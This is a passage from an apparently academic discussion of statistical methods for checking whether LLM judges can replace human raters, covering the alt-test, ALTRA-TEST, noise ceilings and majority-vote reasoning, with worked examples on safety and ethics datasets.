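On normative items, the range can be much wider, and the test is easiest to pass where raters are least consistent with one another. The three human pairs in the first *EUDAIMONIA* study had kappas of 0.70, 0.93 and 0.63, so σ would be 0.13. A judge could fall 0.13 below the average human pair and still count as human-like.

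### The alt-test

Neither method fixes in advance how much worse than a person a judge may be, or takes account of how many items it takes to find out. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, do both with a replacement test that they call the alt-test. It needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items in most cases. For categorical labels, it works like this:

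1. Set one rater aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters whose label the judge matches, and the share whose label the set-aside rater matches.
2. Compare the two shares. The judge wins the item if its share is higher, loses if it is lower, and ties if the shares are equal. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Let J be the share of items that the judge wins or ties, and H the share that the rater wins or ties. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether J is greater than H − ε, where ε is a margin that reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
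4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all declared wins at or below 5%.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of raters that the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Ties count for both sides, so they cancel out. The judge's losses minus its wins, as a share of all items, must be significantly below ε.

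Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. The choice of ε strongly affected the results of their experiments with ten datasets, where nearly every judge passed in nearly every case once ε was above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values make the test more lenient when the raters are experts, because experts cost more to replace. That is reasonable if the aim is to save money, but a safety team may care more about the harm a wrong verdict could do. Calderon and colleagues accept that as a reason to choose a different ε.

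A model can pass the test on a dataset where its accuracy is lower and fail on one where its accuracy is higher. On a dataset in which four experts assessed the emotional support that LLMs offer to queer youth, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 63% of the time, but it beat three of the four experts and passed. On a sample from MT-Bench, the benchmark that made the parity argument popular in 2023, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. The experts agreed with each other about equally often on the two sets, but the MT-Bench sample had only 120 items, compared with 880 in the other. That may have been too few for the test to establish parity. Still, none of the six models passed on the MT-Bench sample.

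A model can also pass the test on a whole dataset but fail it on parts of the data. The experts judged ten aspects of emotional support. Every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other aspects, which often required more emotional intelligence or knowledge of context.

### Three raters and a yes-or-no question

The alt-test has an odd property when a validation set has three raters and two labels, as many sets for normative items do. In the earlier shift item, for example, two raters call the excuse unreasonable and one calls it reasonable.

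If the rater set aside is one of the two who said "unreasonable", the remaining two disagree. Any answer then matches exactly one of them, so the judge and the rater tie. If the rater set aside is the dissenter, the remaining two both said "unreasonable", and the dissenter matches neither. The judge wins if it said "unreasonable", because it matches both, and ties if it said "reasonable", because it matches neither.

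| Raters' labels | Judge's label | Against a rater in the majority | Against the dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Same as the raters | Tie | – |
| 3–0 | Different | Loss | – |
| 2–1 | Same as the majority | Tie | Win |
| 2–1 | Same as the dissenter | Tie | Tie |

The judge can't lose a split item. Only the items on which all three raters agree can count against it.

A judge can have a winning rate of 1 while matching the majority label on only 65 of 100 items. Suppose three raters agree on 70 items and split on 30, and each is the dissenter on 10. The judge agrees with the dissenter on all 30 split items and disagrees with all three raters on five of the others. Against each rater, it loses on five items and ties on 95, so the difference is 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.012. The correction requires p-values of at most 0.027 when all three are equal, so the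 judge beats all three raters.

The table shows the largest number of unanimous verdicts, out of 70, that a judge could contradict and still pass.

| Judge's side on the 30 split items | ε = 0.1 (crowd workers) | ε = 0.2 (experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 5 | 13 |
| Always the majority | 11 | 19 |

A judge that agrees with the majority on split items gets ten wins against each rater, which offset its losses on other items. With the margin used for experts, it could contradict all three raters on more than a quarter of the items they agreed on and still pass.

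Ties also inflate the measure that Calderon and colleagues propose for ranking judges, the average of J over all raters. They interpret this average as the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as a random rater's. The judge that always sides with the dissenter and makes five further errors scores 0.95.

### What this means for contested items

A supporter of parity can argue that if one of three competent people finds an excuse reasonable, a fourth person who says so is no worse a rater than the others. Penalising an LLM judge for the same answer would, on this view, hold it to a standard that the dissenter also failed to meet.

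But the rule scores split items one at a time, and a judge could lean the same way on all of them. Suppose the three raters unanimously call 35 outputs wrong and 35 acceptable, and split on 30, with a majority for "wrong" on half of those. By majority label, 50% of the outputs are wrong. A judge that agrees with every unanimous verdict and answers "acceptable" on every split item never loses an item and easily passes the alt-test, but it calls only 35% of the outputs wrong. Used to estimate how often a model behaves wrongly, this judge would give a figure 15 points lower than the majority labels do.

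More raters help somewhat. With five, a judge still cannot lose to any rater on an item that splits them 3–2, but if it sides with a lone dissenter, it loses to each of the other four.

Rare violations cause a similar problem. Calderon and colleagues point out that on one set of ratings, where 89% of the majority scores were 5, a judge that always gave a 5 would pass. Similarly, if three raters checking policy adherence unanimously find five violations in 100 replies, a judge that never flags anything does worse than the raters on only those five and passes with the margin used for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would make those five misses count for much more.

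For subjective tasks such as hate speech, they suggest giving extra weight to items that a single rater flags, or to raters from minority groups. Either change could stop a judge from passing merely by siding with the majority. But someone then has to decide whose dissent deserves extra weight, and parity provides no basis for that decision.

A judge can pass the alt-test even when raters disagree heavily, although Calderon and colleagues expect it to fail because the comparisons become too noisy to show an advantage. If three raters and a judge all flip coins on 100 yes-or-no items, the judge can expect about 12 wins and 12 losses against each rater. The difference is close to zero, so at the margin for experts the judge nearly always passes. In the later study by Omar and colleagues, six of seven judges passed on ratings of speech quality with a human alpha of 0.05, while none of 11 passed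 on a set of irony labels with an alpha of 0.20.

### ALTRA-TEST

The alt-test requires raters who each label many of the same items. Crowdsourced datasets often lack such raters because workers come and go, and some datasets do not record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alt-test, designed ALTRA-TEST for such data. It checks whether a panel of raters agrees less when the judge takes a place on it, whereas the alt-test compares the judge with one rater at a time.

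The test repeatedly resamples the data, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap. In each round, it draws items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy of this panel and replaces one human label per item with the judge's. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for both versions, gives a human alpha (αₕ) and a mixed alpha (αₘ). For panels of three, each round produces the number

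αₘ − αₕ + 0.1 × (1 − αₕ)

The last term is the margin, which lets the judge increase disagreement by up to 10%, since 1 − αₕ measures how much the humans disagree. The judge passes if the whole expression is above zero in at least about 95% of rounds.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% using simulations with known correct labels. With 200 items, judges that made fewer errors than the simulated raters passed 98% of the time, and judges that made more passed 1% of the time. When there were only two labels, as in many policy-adherence items, the better judges passed only 82% of the time. The researchers also checked the test on real data, using images with known contents. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Researchers cannot run that check on ethical items, which have no known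 answers.

The main experiments covered 18 models and 20 datasets. When the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset pairs, or 35%. In 49 of those, the mixed panel agreed more than the human one. When Omar and colleagues used each judge's best prompt, 95 pairs passed. This figure is somewhat generous, because a judge with up to five prompts has several chances to pass on the same items.

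### Safety, moral verdicts and hate speech

Three of the datasets are close to the normative items. DICES-350 has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Scruples has people's moral verdicts on real-life anecdotes, with five possible labels. Measuring Hate Speech has ratings of the severity of hate speech from a pool of nearly 8,000 people.

| Dataset | Human alpha | Margin | Judges that pass with their best prompt |
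|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 0.20 | 0.080 | Gemma-3-12B, Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Scruples | 0.38 | 0.062 | Gemini-3.1 Pro, Gemini-3.7 Flash, Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite, probably GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.53 | 0.047 | None |

The Scruples row is partly inferred from totals. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, and no judge passed on the other four, so it must have passed on Scruples. The results for the other two Gemini models were inferred in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Terra's result is less certain because its mixed alpha of 0.39 was barely above the human alpha.

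Passing on one kind of normative item does not reliably predict passing on another. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, did best on conversational safety, with a mixed alpha of 0.22, but its best mixed alpha on moral verdicts was 0.27, far below the human 0.38. Gemini-3.7 Flash reached 0.45 on moral verdicts and no more than 0.10 on safety. Results also varied with the prompt, as Gemini-3.1 Pro's mixed alpha on DICES-350 was 0.20 when the prompt included examples and about 0.15 with any other prompt.

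Judges did not pass more easily where humans agreed more. On hate speech, Gemini-3.1 Pro's best mixed alpha was 0.51, only slightly below the human 0.53, but the allowed margin was narrower than that gap, so the judge failed. On a set of ratings of how lonely a writer seemed, the human alpha was 0.90 and every judge fell far short of passing.

### How weak a judge can pass

The margin grows with human disagreement so that the test can work on subjective tasks. It also means that when the raters disagree more with each other, a judge can agree with them less and still pass.

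A formula in the paper shows by how much. A mixed panel of three contains one pair of humans and two pairs of a human and the judge. If the judge uses each label as often as the raters do, and αⱼ is its alpha with a single rater, then

αₘ = (αₕ + 2αⱼ) / 3

Given enough items, the judge passes if αₘ is greater than αₕ − 0.1 × (1 − αₕ), which works out to

αⱼ > αₕ − 0.15 × (1 − αₕ)

The judge needs an alpha of at least 0.46 with a typical rater on the hate-speech dataset, where the human alpha is 0.53. It needs 0.29 on Scruples, where the human alpha is 0.38, and only 0.08 on DICES-350, which is less than half the human alpha of 0.20. In practice it needs more, because a few hundred items leave some uncertainty. The requirement reaches zero at a human alpha of 0.13. Below that, a judge that assigns labels at random would pass if the dataset were large enough.

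Omar and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with 200 items. A random judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, in 6% to 12% when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in none when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. They therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. They note that the test evaluates whether a judge can replace a human rater, not whether the labels contain a useful signal. A random judge can pass at low alpha because it is as good as another rater when the raters are close to random.

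Proponents of the parity view who accept a minimum like this concede that matching people is enough only if people agree with each other to some degree. Parity alone doesn't determine how much agreement is needed. DICES-350, with an alpha of 0.20, only just meets the minimum.

### Raters who form groups

ALTRA-TEST draws its labels from the whole pool of raters, so if the raters form two groups that each answer consistently but disagree with each other, the larger group has more influence on the result.

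Omar and colleagues simulated ten raters split into two groups, ranging from nine against one to five against five. A judge that followed the larger group passed the test at high rates, even when it was somewhat more error-prone than the raters, while one that followed a heavily outnumbered group rarely passed, even when it was less error-prone. Omar and colleagues consider this correct if the goal is to preserve what the pool has in common. If the smaller group's view matters in its own right, they advise running the test separately within each group.

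In DICES-350, the raters fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Of the four judges that had passed with the whole pool, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

The failures were narrow, and the requirement was not quite the same for every group. Latinx raters had the highest internal agreement, with an alpha of 0.25, so their margin was the smallest. White raters had an alpha of 0.14, and by the formula above a judge needs hardly any agreement with them to pass. Eight of the 13 groups had alphas below the recommended minimum of 0.2. A pass in those groups is weak evidence that the judge represents them, and the failures among Latinx raters may partly reflect a stricter requirement.

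### Not worse, or not different

The parity argument usually combines the claim that nobody can tell the judge from another rater with the claim that replacing a rater with the judge loses nothing. Statisticians test these claims separately. A non-inferiority test checks that the judge is not worse than a human rater by more than a set margin, and an equivalence test also checks that it is not better by more than that margin. The alt-test and ALTRA-TEST are both non-inferiority tests.

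The same judge can pass a non-inferiority test and fail an equivalence test. On Scruples, adding Gemini-3.1 Pro to the panel raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. By the formula above, the judge's alpha with a typical rater was about 0.49, so it agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. It comfortably passes a non-inferiority test, but would fail an equivalence test with the same margin of 0.062 because the increase of 0.07 is larger.

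When a model's answers are scored against a single label per item, there is little reason to fail a judge for agreeing with people more closely than another person would. Such high agreement is a problem when the labels are supposed to show how people differ, because a judge that always gives the most common answer makes opinion look more uniform than it is. The alt-test goes furthest in rewarding such a judge. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with categorical labels, a judge gets the best possible score on their measure by always returning the majority label, which no individual rater does.

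Equivalence is also much harder to demonstrate. Omar and colleagues built an equivalence version of ALTRA-TEST with a slightly wider margin of 12.5%. In simulations, a judge exactly as error-prone as the raters passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A validation set of 90 items, like the first one in *EUDAIMONIA*, is therefore far too small to show that a judge is equivalent to a rater by this standard. Even passing the test would show only that the judge leaves the level of agreement unchanged, not that it gives each answer as often as people do on a particular item.

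Results on DICES-350 depend heavily on the choice of test. Omar and colleagues applied several tests, including the Statistical Turing Test (an equivalence test that He and colleagues published in 2025), to the same labels from 11 judges.

| Judge | Alt-test | ALTRA-TEST, whole pool | ALTRA-TEST, every group | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
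| Gemini-3.1 Pro | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Five other judges | Pass | Fail | – | Fail |
| Two other judges | Fail | Fail | – | Fail |

Nine of the 11 judges passed the alt-test for replacing a human rater, four passed ALTRA-TEST and two passed the equivalence test, but none passed all four versions. Gemma-3-12B failed the equivalence test because it might raise agreement by too much. On the nine datasets where both could run, the alt-test and ALTRA-TEST gave the same answer in 68 of 94 cases. A claim that a judge "performs at human level" on safety ratings therefore means little without the name of the test and its margin.

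### Replacing one rater or all of them

Each of these tests compares the judge with a single rater or treats it as one member of a panel. In practice, the judge usually replaces the whole panel, and matching one rater does not show that it can do that.

Suppose three people each read a clear policy correctly on 80% of items and make their errors independently. Their majority label is then correct on about 90% of items. Replacing one of them with a judge that is equally accurate and errs independently of them leaves that figure unchanged. Replacing all three with that judge lowers it to 80%. Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote would not recover much of the difference if the judge repeats its errors, as the one in Im's airline study nearly always did.

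A judge that passes a replacement test can stand in for a rater in a study that would have accepted one person's label for each item. If the study would have used the majority label of three people, the judge has to be compared with that majority label.

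## The view that human agreement is not a ceiling

People usually prefer a majority label to one person's label because raters make mistakes, and different raters tend to make different ones. On this view, every item has an answer that all the raters are trying to give, and each label is a noisy estimate of it. A judge with less noise than the raters could be better than any of them, but it would still disagree with each of them fairly often because it would not repeat their errors.

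Many researchers have assumed that no system can do better than human agreement. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared human and automatic labels for tweets in 13 languages. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The "practical ceiling" in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* applies the same idea to LLM judges.

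### Three raters who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose three raters label replies as compliant or as violations. Each is right 80% of the time on both kinds of reply, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A perfect judge agrees with a rater whenever that rater is right, which is 80% of the time. This is 12 points higher than the rate at which human raters agree with each other.

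The majority label is right when all three raters are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A perfect judge matches the majority on 89.6% of items. A judge that is only as accurate as a rater, with errors independent of theirs, matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738

A rater matches the majority more often, because the rater's own vote helps decide it. A rater differs from the majority only when the other two outvote them, which happens on 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 16% of items, so the rater matches it on the other 84%.

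| | Match with one other rater | Match with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three raters | 68% | 84% |
| A judge as accurate as a rater | 68% | 73.8% |
| A perfect judge | 80% | 89.6% |

If half the replies are violations, the perfect judge has a kappa of 0.60 with a single rater, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) made the same point with simulations. In the simplest one, two annotators gave each item one of two labels with some randomness, and a statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the model agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.16. The model always chose the more probable label, so it avoided the randomness in the annotators' choices.

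Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, hid from the model a variable that the annotators used, and added some randomness to the model's answers. The model still did better than human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations, including one the researchers consider realistic, in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model fell behind mostly when the hidden variable was important and the model's answers were noisy.

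An LLM judge has usually not learned from the labels of the raters it is compared with. Like the model with the hidden variable, it may lack something that the raters take into account. The simulations show that a judge can exceed human agreement, but researchers still have to show that a particular judge does.

### Pairwise and consensus baselines

Researchers often compare how often a judge matches the majority with how often two raters match each other. This comparison favours the judge. In the example, a judge that is right on 73% of items matches the majority on 68%, the same rate at which two raters agree. The judge would appear to be as good as the raters, although it makes about a third more errors than they do.

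The effect also appears in real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares each LLM with individual coders to treat both alike. When the reference is instead the majority of three coders, the LLMs' alpha rises by 0.08 on average. *EUDAIMONIA* also avoids the mismatch by comparing its judge with one rater at a time.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of persuasive arguments matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, which the paper calls substantially above the 56% at which people agreed with each other. If the raters were equally accurate and erred independently, 56% agreement would mean each was right about 67% of the time. Another rater would then match the majority of three raters on 59% of pairs, and the majority of a larger group on at most 67%. The judge would still do better than another rater, but by 5 to 13 points instead of the 16 points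 between the reported figures.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge of validity and the combined label of five experts. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the paper concludes that the judge is comparable to the experts. But a judge normally agrees more with a combined label than with a single expert's labels, so a kappa that only equals the lowest between two experts suggests that this judge is somewhat worse than a typical expert.

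The correction also matters for the ethical items that Machidon and colleagues used, where the strongest models appear to do about as well as the human raters. The models match the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, and pairs of raters agree on 88.1% on average. That level of agreement implies that the three raters split on about 18% of the items, and how often a fourth rater would match the majority depends on why they split. If people in general are evenly divided on some items and agree on the rest, about 24% of the items must be evenly divided, because three raters give the same answer to a quarter of such items by chance. A fourth rater would then match the majority on half of the divided items and all of the others, or 88% overall, which is level with the models. If the dissenters instead made independent errors, a fourth rater would match the majority on 93% of items, about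 four points more than the models.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, report both kinds of comparison for a judge of AI-generated images. The judge's kappa with the majority of four annotators was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two annotators. Its kappa with each individual annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. These individual comparisons are like for like, and they suggest that the judge is about as good as a fifth annotator.

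### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score a judge could reach against noisy labels. In the example with three raters, the ceiling is 80% against one rater and 89.6% against their majority. In practice nobody knows how accurate the raters are, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the labels.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, calculated two reference points for correlations. They asked 304 people how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical feature, and compared LLMs with the average ratings.

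One reference point is the leave-one-rater-out correlation, which is the correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of the other raters' scores, averaged over all raters. This is the correlation a typical rater achieves, so a good judge can exceed it, although Wan and colleagues call it a ceiling.

The other comes from the reliability of the mean. It treats each rating as the item's true score plus independent noise. If the true scores have variance T, the noise in one rating has variance N, and each item has k ratings, then the reliability of the mean rating is:

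R = T / (T + N/k)

The reliability of the mean ratings, R, is the share of their variation that comes from true differences between items. A judge that knew every true score would correlate with the mean ratings at √R, so √R is the ceiling.

If T = 1, N = 4 and each question has 17 raters, about the average in Wan and colleagues' study, two raters correlate at 0.20. A typical rater correlates with the mean of the other 16 at 0.40, and the ceiling is 0.90. A judge that correlates with the mean at 0.60 is therefore better than a typical rater but well short of perfect. Comparing its 0.60 with the 0.20 between two raters would greatly exaggerate its advantage.

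Because noise in the ratings lowers, or attenuates, the judge's correlation, researchers can correct for it by dividing by the ceiling:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √R

For this judge, the result is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. If the study had used only one rater per item, the observed correlation would have been about 0.30 and the ceiling 0.45, which again gives 0.67. The correction makes studies with different numbers of raters easier to compare. Some versions also correct for random variation in the judge's own scores, which is inappropriate when the judge will score each item once, because the same variation will affect the results.

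The method makes it possible to compare the two correlations from Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study of business decisions, 0.158 between two managers and 0.715 between the judge and the mean of all 16. When r is the average correlation between two raters, the reliability of the mean is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the managers, R is 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87. Under the same model, a typical manager's judgments would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. The judge's ranking of the decisions was therefore much closer to the managers' collective ranking than a typical manager's was.

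### Problems with estimating a ceiling

Some published ceilings come from comparing each rater with the pooled label of all raters, which includes that rater's own vote. Bavaresco and colleagues estimate an "upper bound" for each dataset this way. In the example with three raters, this method would give 84%, although a perfect judge scores 89.6%. On one of their datasets, of recipe ratings, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.78 with the pooled scores, above the supposed upper bound of 0.65.

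Having few raters causes another error. Suppose again that each rater has an 80% chance of giving the correct label, so no judge can match a new rater more than 80% of the time. If researchers estimate this limit from three labels per item, using the share of raters who chose the majority label, they get 84% on average. The estimate is too high because all three raters agree by chance on about half of the items, and those items then appear to have no noise.

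Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated what share of a classifier's errors were unavoidable on a set of online comments with about 3.4 emotion labels each. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible score. Inoshita warns that using the same labels to set the ceiling and to score the system can make its performance falsely appear superhuman, and instead uses different raters' labels for each. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

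Comparing both the judge and a held-out rater against the same people avoids many of these problems. ALTRA-TEST does something similar by comparing panels of equal size. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four people and an LLM labelled the stance of 40 statements. The researchers removed one person at a time and checked whether that person or the LLM was closer to the mean of the other three. Averaged over the four rounds, the LLM was closer for 21 statements and the removed person for four, with 15 ties.

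This result is good evidence that the LLM's labels are close to the average view, but that can be easy to achieve. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people and LLM judges scored figures from scientific papers on a scale of 1 to 10. The best judge was within one point of the raters' mean on 93.4% of figures, while two raters were within one point of each other on 71.5%. Deng and colleagues note that these percentages measure different things.

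Even a leave-one-rater-out comparison would be misleading here. Raters missed the mean of the other raters by 0.70 points on average, and the best judge missed the raters' mean by 0.42. Because most figures scored close to 8, a constant score of 8.13 would have missed by only 0.57. That error is smaller than a typical rater's, even though a constant score can't distinguish good figures from bad ones. The judge's correlation of 0.60 with the mean scores is better evidence that the judge can distinguish them.

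### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. His jury theorem concerns voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of five raters is right on 94% of items, and the majority vote of nine is right on 98%.

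The theorem also implies that if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right on 35% of items and a majority of five on 32%.

Researchers often rely on this reasoning when they use majority labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), for example, uses the majority label from three crowd workers as ground truth for whether social media posts about US elections are harmful. It cites earlier work showing that majority voting produces good labels if annotators are reasonably reliable, and that the error rate falls exponentially with more annotators.

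Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, developed a way to test whether a model is more accurate than the average rater without knowing the right answers or assuming that raters' errors are independent. If a rater is no less likely to be right on an item when another rater is right on it, two equally accurate raters agree at least as often as the square of their accuracy, so their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement. In the example, this limit is √0.68, or about 0.82.

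The test then treats the model's rate of agreement with the majority label as a lower bound on its accuracy. This is valid if, whenever the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to give the same wrong label. The test is quite strict. In the example, a perfect judge passes easily, scoring 0.896 against a threshold of 0.82, but a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 0.817 and just fails, even though it makes half as many errors as a rater.

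Xu, Walder and Xu tested both assumptions on images in which people had to identify the most common colour or shape, and both held. They recommend collecting a small set of correct labels to check the assumptions on other tasks. Ethical items have no obvious source of such labels.

### How the assumptions can fail on ethical items

The argument holds only if the correct answer is the same for every rater. In the item about the man who backs out of a Saturday shift, raters who imagine an ambulance driver and raters who imagine a postal worker are answering different questions. Adding raters shows more precisely which assumption about his job is most common, but it does not show whether his excuse is reasonable. The same problem arises if raters hold different values.

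Raters must also be right more often than not on each kind of item, and good overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's replies are subtly manipulative, and each rater notices the manipulation only 40% of the time. A majority vote of three raters catches 35% of these replies. A judge that recognises all of them loses points on the other 65%, and adding raters lowers its score further.

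If raters are right only slightly more often than not, a single label is a poor way to compare judges. When raters are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with a given rater on 60% of items, a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees on 56%, and a coin flip agrees on 50%. A sample of 100 items is too small to reliably tell the first two apart. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that uncertain labels can make experts and non-experts hard to distinguish.

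Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because the raters may come from similar backgrounds, follow the same instructions and react to the same features of a reply. Suppose that a polite tone misleads every rater on a tenth of the items. On the rest, each rater is right 89% of the time and errs independently, so each rater's overall accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of three raters is right on 87% of items, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 90%.

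A perfect judge matches this majority on 87% of items. A judge that is also misled by the polite tone, but is otherwise always right, matches it on 97%, so the worse judge ranks higher when judges are scored by agreement with the majority. The test by Xu, Walder and Xu would put the worse judge's accuracy at 97% or more when it is really 90%, because that judge repeats most of the majority's errors.

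LLMs learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so shared errors of this kind are plausible. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that humans and LLM judges may sometimes appear aligned because similar biases affect both. LLM judges may share errors with one another too. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a vote of five LLMs agreed with the human majority slightly less than a vote of three did. Correlated errors could explain this, or the extra models may have been less accurate.

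A judge can also have a bias that the raters do not share and that agreement figures do not reveal. In Xu, Zeng and Zhao's first validation, the judge looked as good as a fifth annotator. They then had two annotators score images for 40 new prompts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge scored images made with one kind of instruction 0.38 points higher than images made with another, while the annotators put the difference at 0.03. Relying on the judge would have led to a false conclusion about which instructions worked better.

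### What an imperfect consensus can still show

Defenders of consensus can reply that a majority can be useful even if the assumptions don't hold exactly. In the polite-tone example, the majority of three is right on 87% of items, compared with 80% for a single rater. Shared errors limit the majority's accuracy, but it is still the better reference. It can also rank judges correctly if they all share the raters' errors to the same degree.

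A different reply is to define the correct answer as the one most people in a specified pool would give, without claiming that it is morally right. If researchers draw raters from that pool at random, each rater is more likely than not to give the majority answer on any item where the pool is not evenly split. The draws are also independent, so this definition and sampling method satisfy Condorcet's assumptions.

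This approach requires many raters on closely divided items. If 60% of the pool would call an excuse unreasonable, a majority of three raters gives that answer only 65% of the time. It takes about 40 raters to reach 90%. Most validation sets have three to five raters per item, so on the most contested items their majority labels are a fairly unreliable guide even to what most of the pool thinks.

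A judge that outperforms individual raters by this measure is good at predicting the pool's majority opinion. That is enough for a company that wants to know which replies most of its users would find harmful, but the result is weaker evidence that the judge can recognise harm most users overlook.

Researchers can learn more by examining items where the judge and the human consensus differ. The MT-Bench paper did this by showing voters the GPT-4 judgments they had disagreed with, but the voters knew which verdict was GPT-4's and may have been swayed by its explanation. A stricter check would show new raters an argument for each answer without revealing which one the judge had chosen.

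## The view that the written policy is the standard

Policy-adherence items come with a written policy that researchers can consult when an LLM judge and human raters disagree. Suppose three raters read the airline conversation, notice the friendly ending and mark the agent's behaviour as compliant, while the judge flags the cancellation as a violation. An ordinary validation study would record the judge's verdict as an error. On the view that the written policy is the standard, the raters are wrong even though they all agree, because the policy forbids the cancellation.

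On this view, raters' labels are still useful as evidence of what the policy requires. How good that evidence is depends on whether the raters read the policy carefully or answered from instinct. For example, if an airline wants to know whether its agent follows the cancellation terms, whether raters like those terms is irrelevant.

The view also implies that the same output can have different correct labels under different policies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) built a small content-labelling model on that principle for the company Zentropi. They wrote permissive to strict policies on hate speech and six other subjects, and trained the model on the same posts with different labels under different policies. The model could not do well by learning what people generally find hateful, because the right label depended on the policy it had been given, whether or not that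 policy was wise.

### Opinion labels and rule-applying labels

Raters can only provide evidence about a policy if researchers ask them to apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. Descriptive labelling asks raters for their own opinions, much like a survey. Prescriptive labelling asks them to set their opinions aside and apply one set of guidelines. Researchers who don't choose between the two get labels that don't properly record raters' opinions or consistently reflect one rule.

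Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by asking three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, giving each group different instructions. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
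| Apply the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The published figures imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of labels in the two groups with low agreement and about a sixth in the third. These rates are too similar to explain the gap in kappa, which resulted from the detailed guidelines.

The group with the short definition is the most relevant to LLM judges. Its members had the same question as the group with guidelines but agreed with each other no more than people who were giving their opinions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with so little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. Many validation studies give raters a criterion of a sentence or two and treat their labels as policy labels. Those labels may be closer to opinions, so a judge that disagrees with them has not necessarily misread the criterion.

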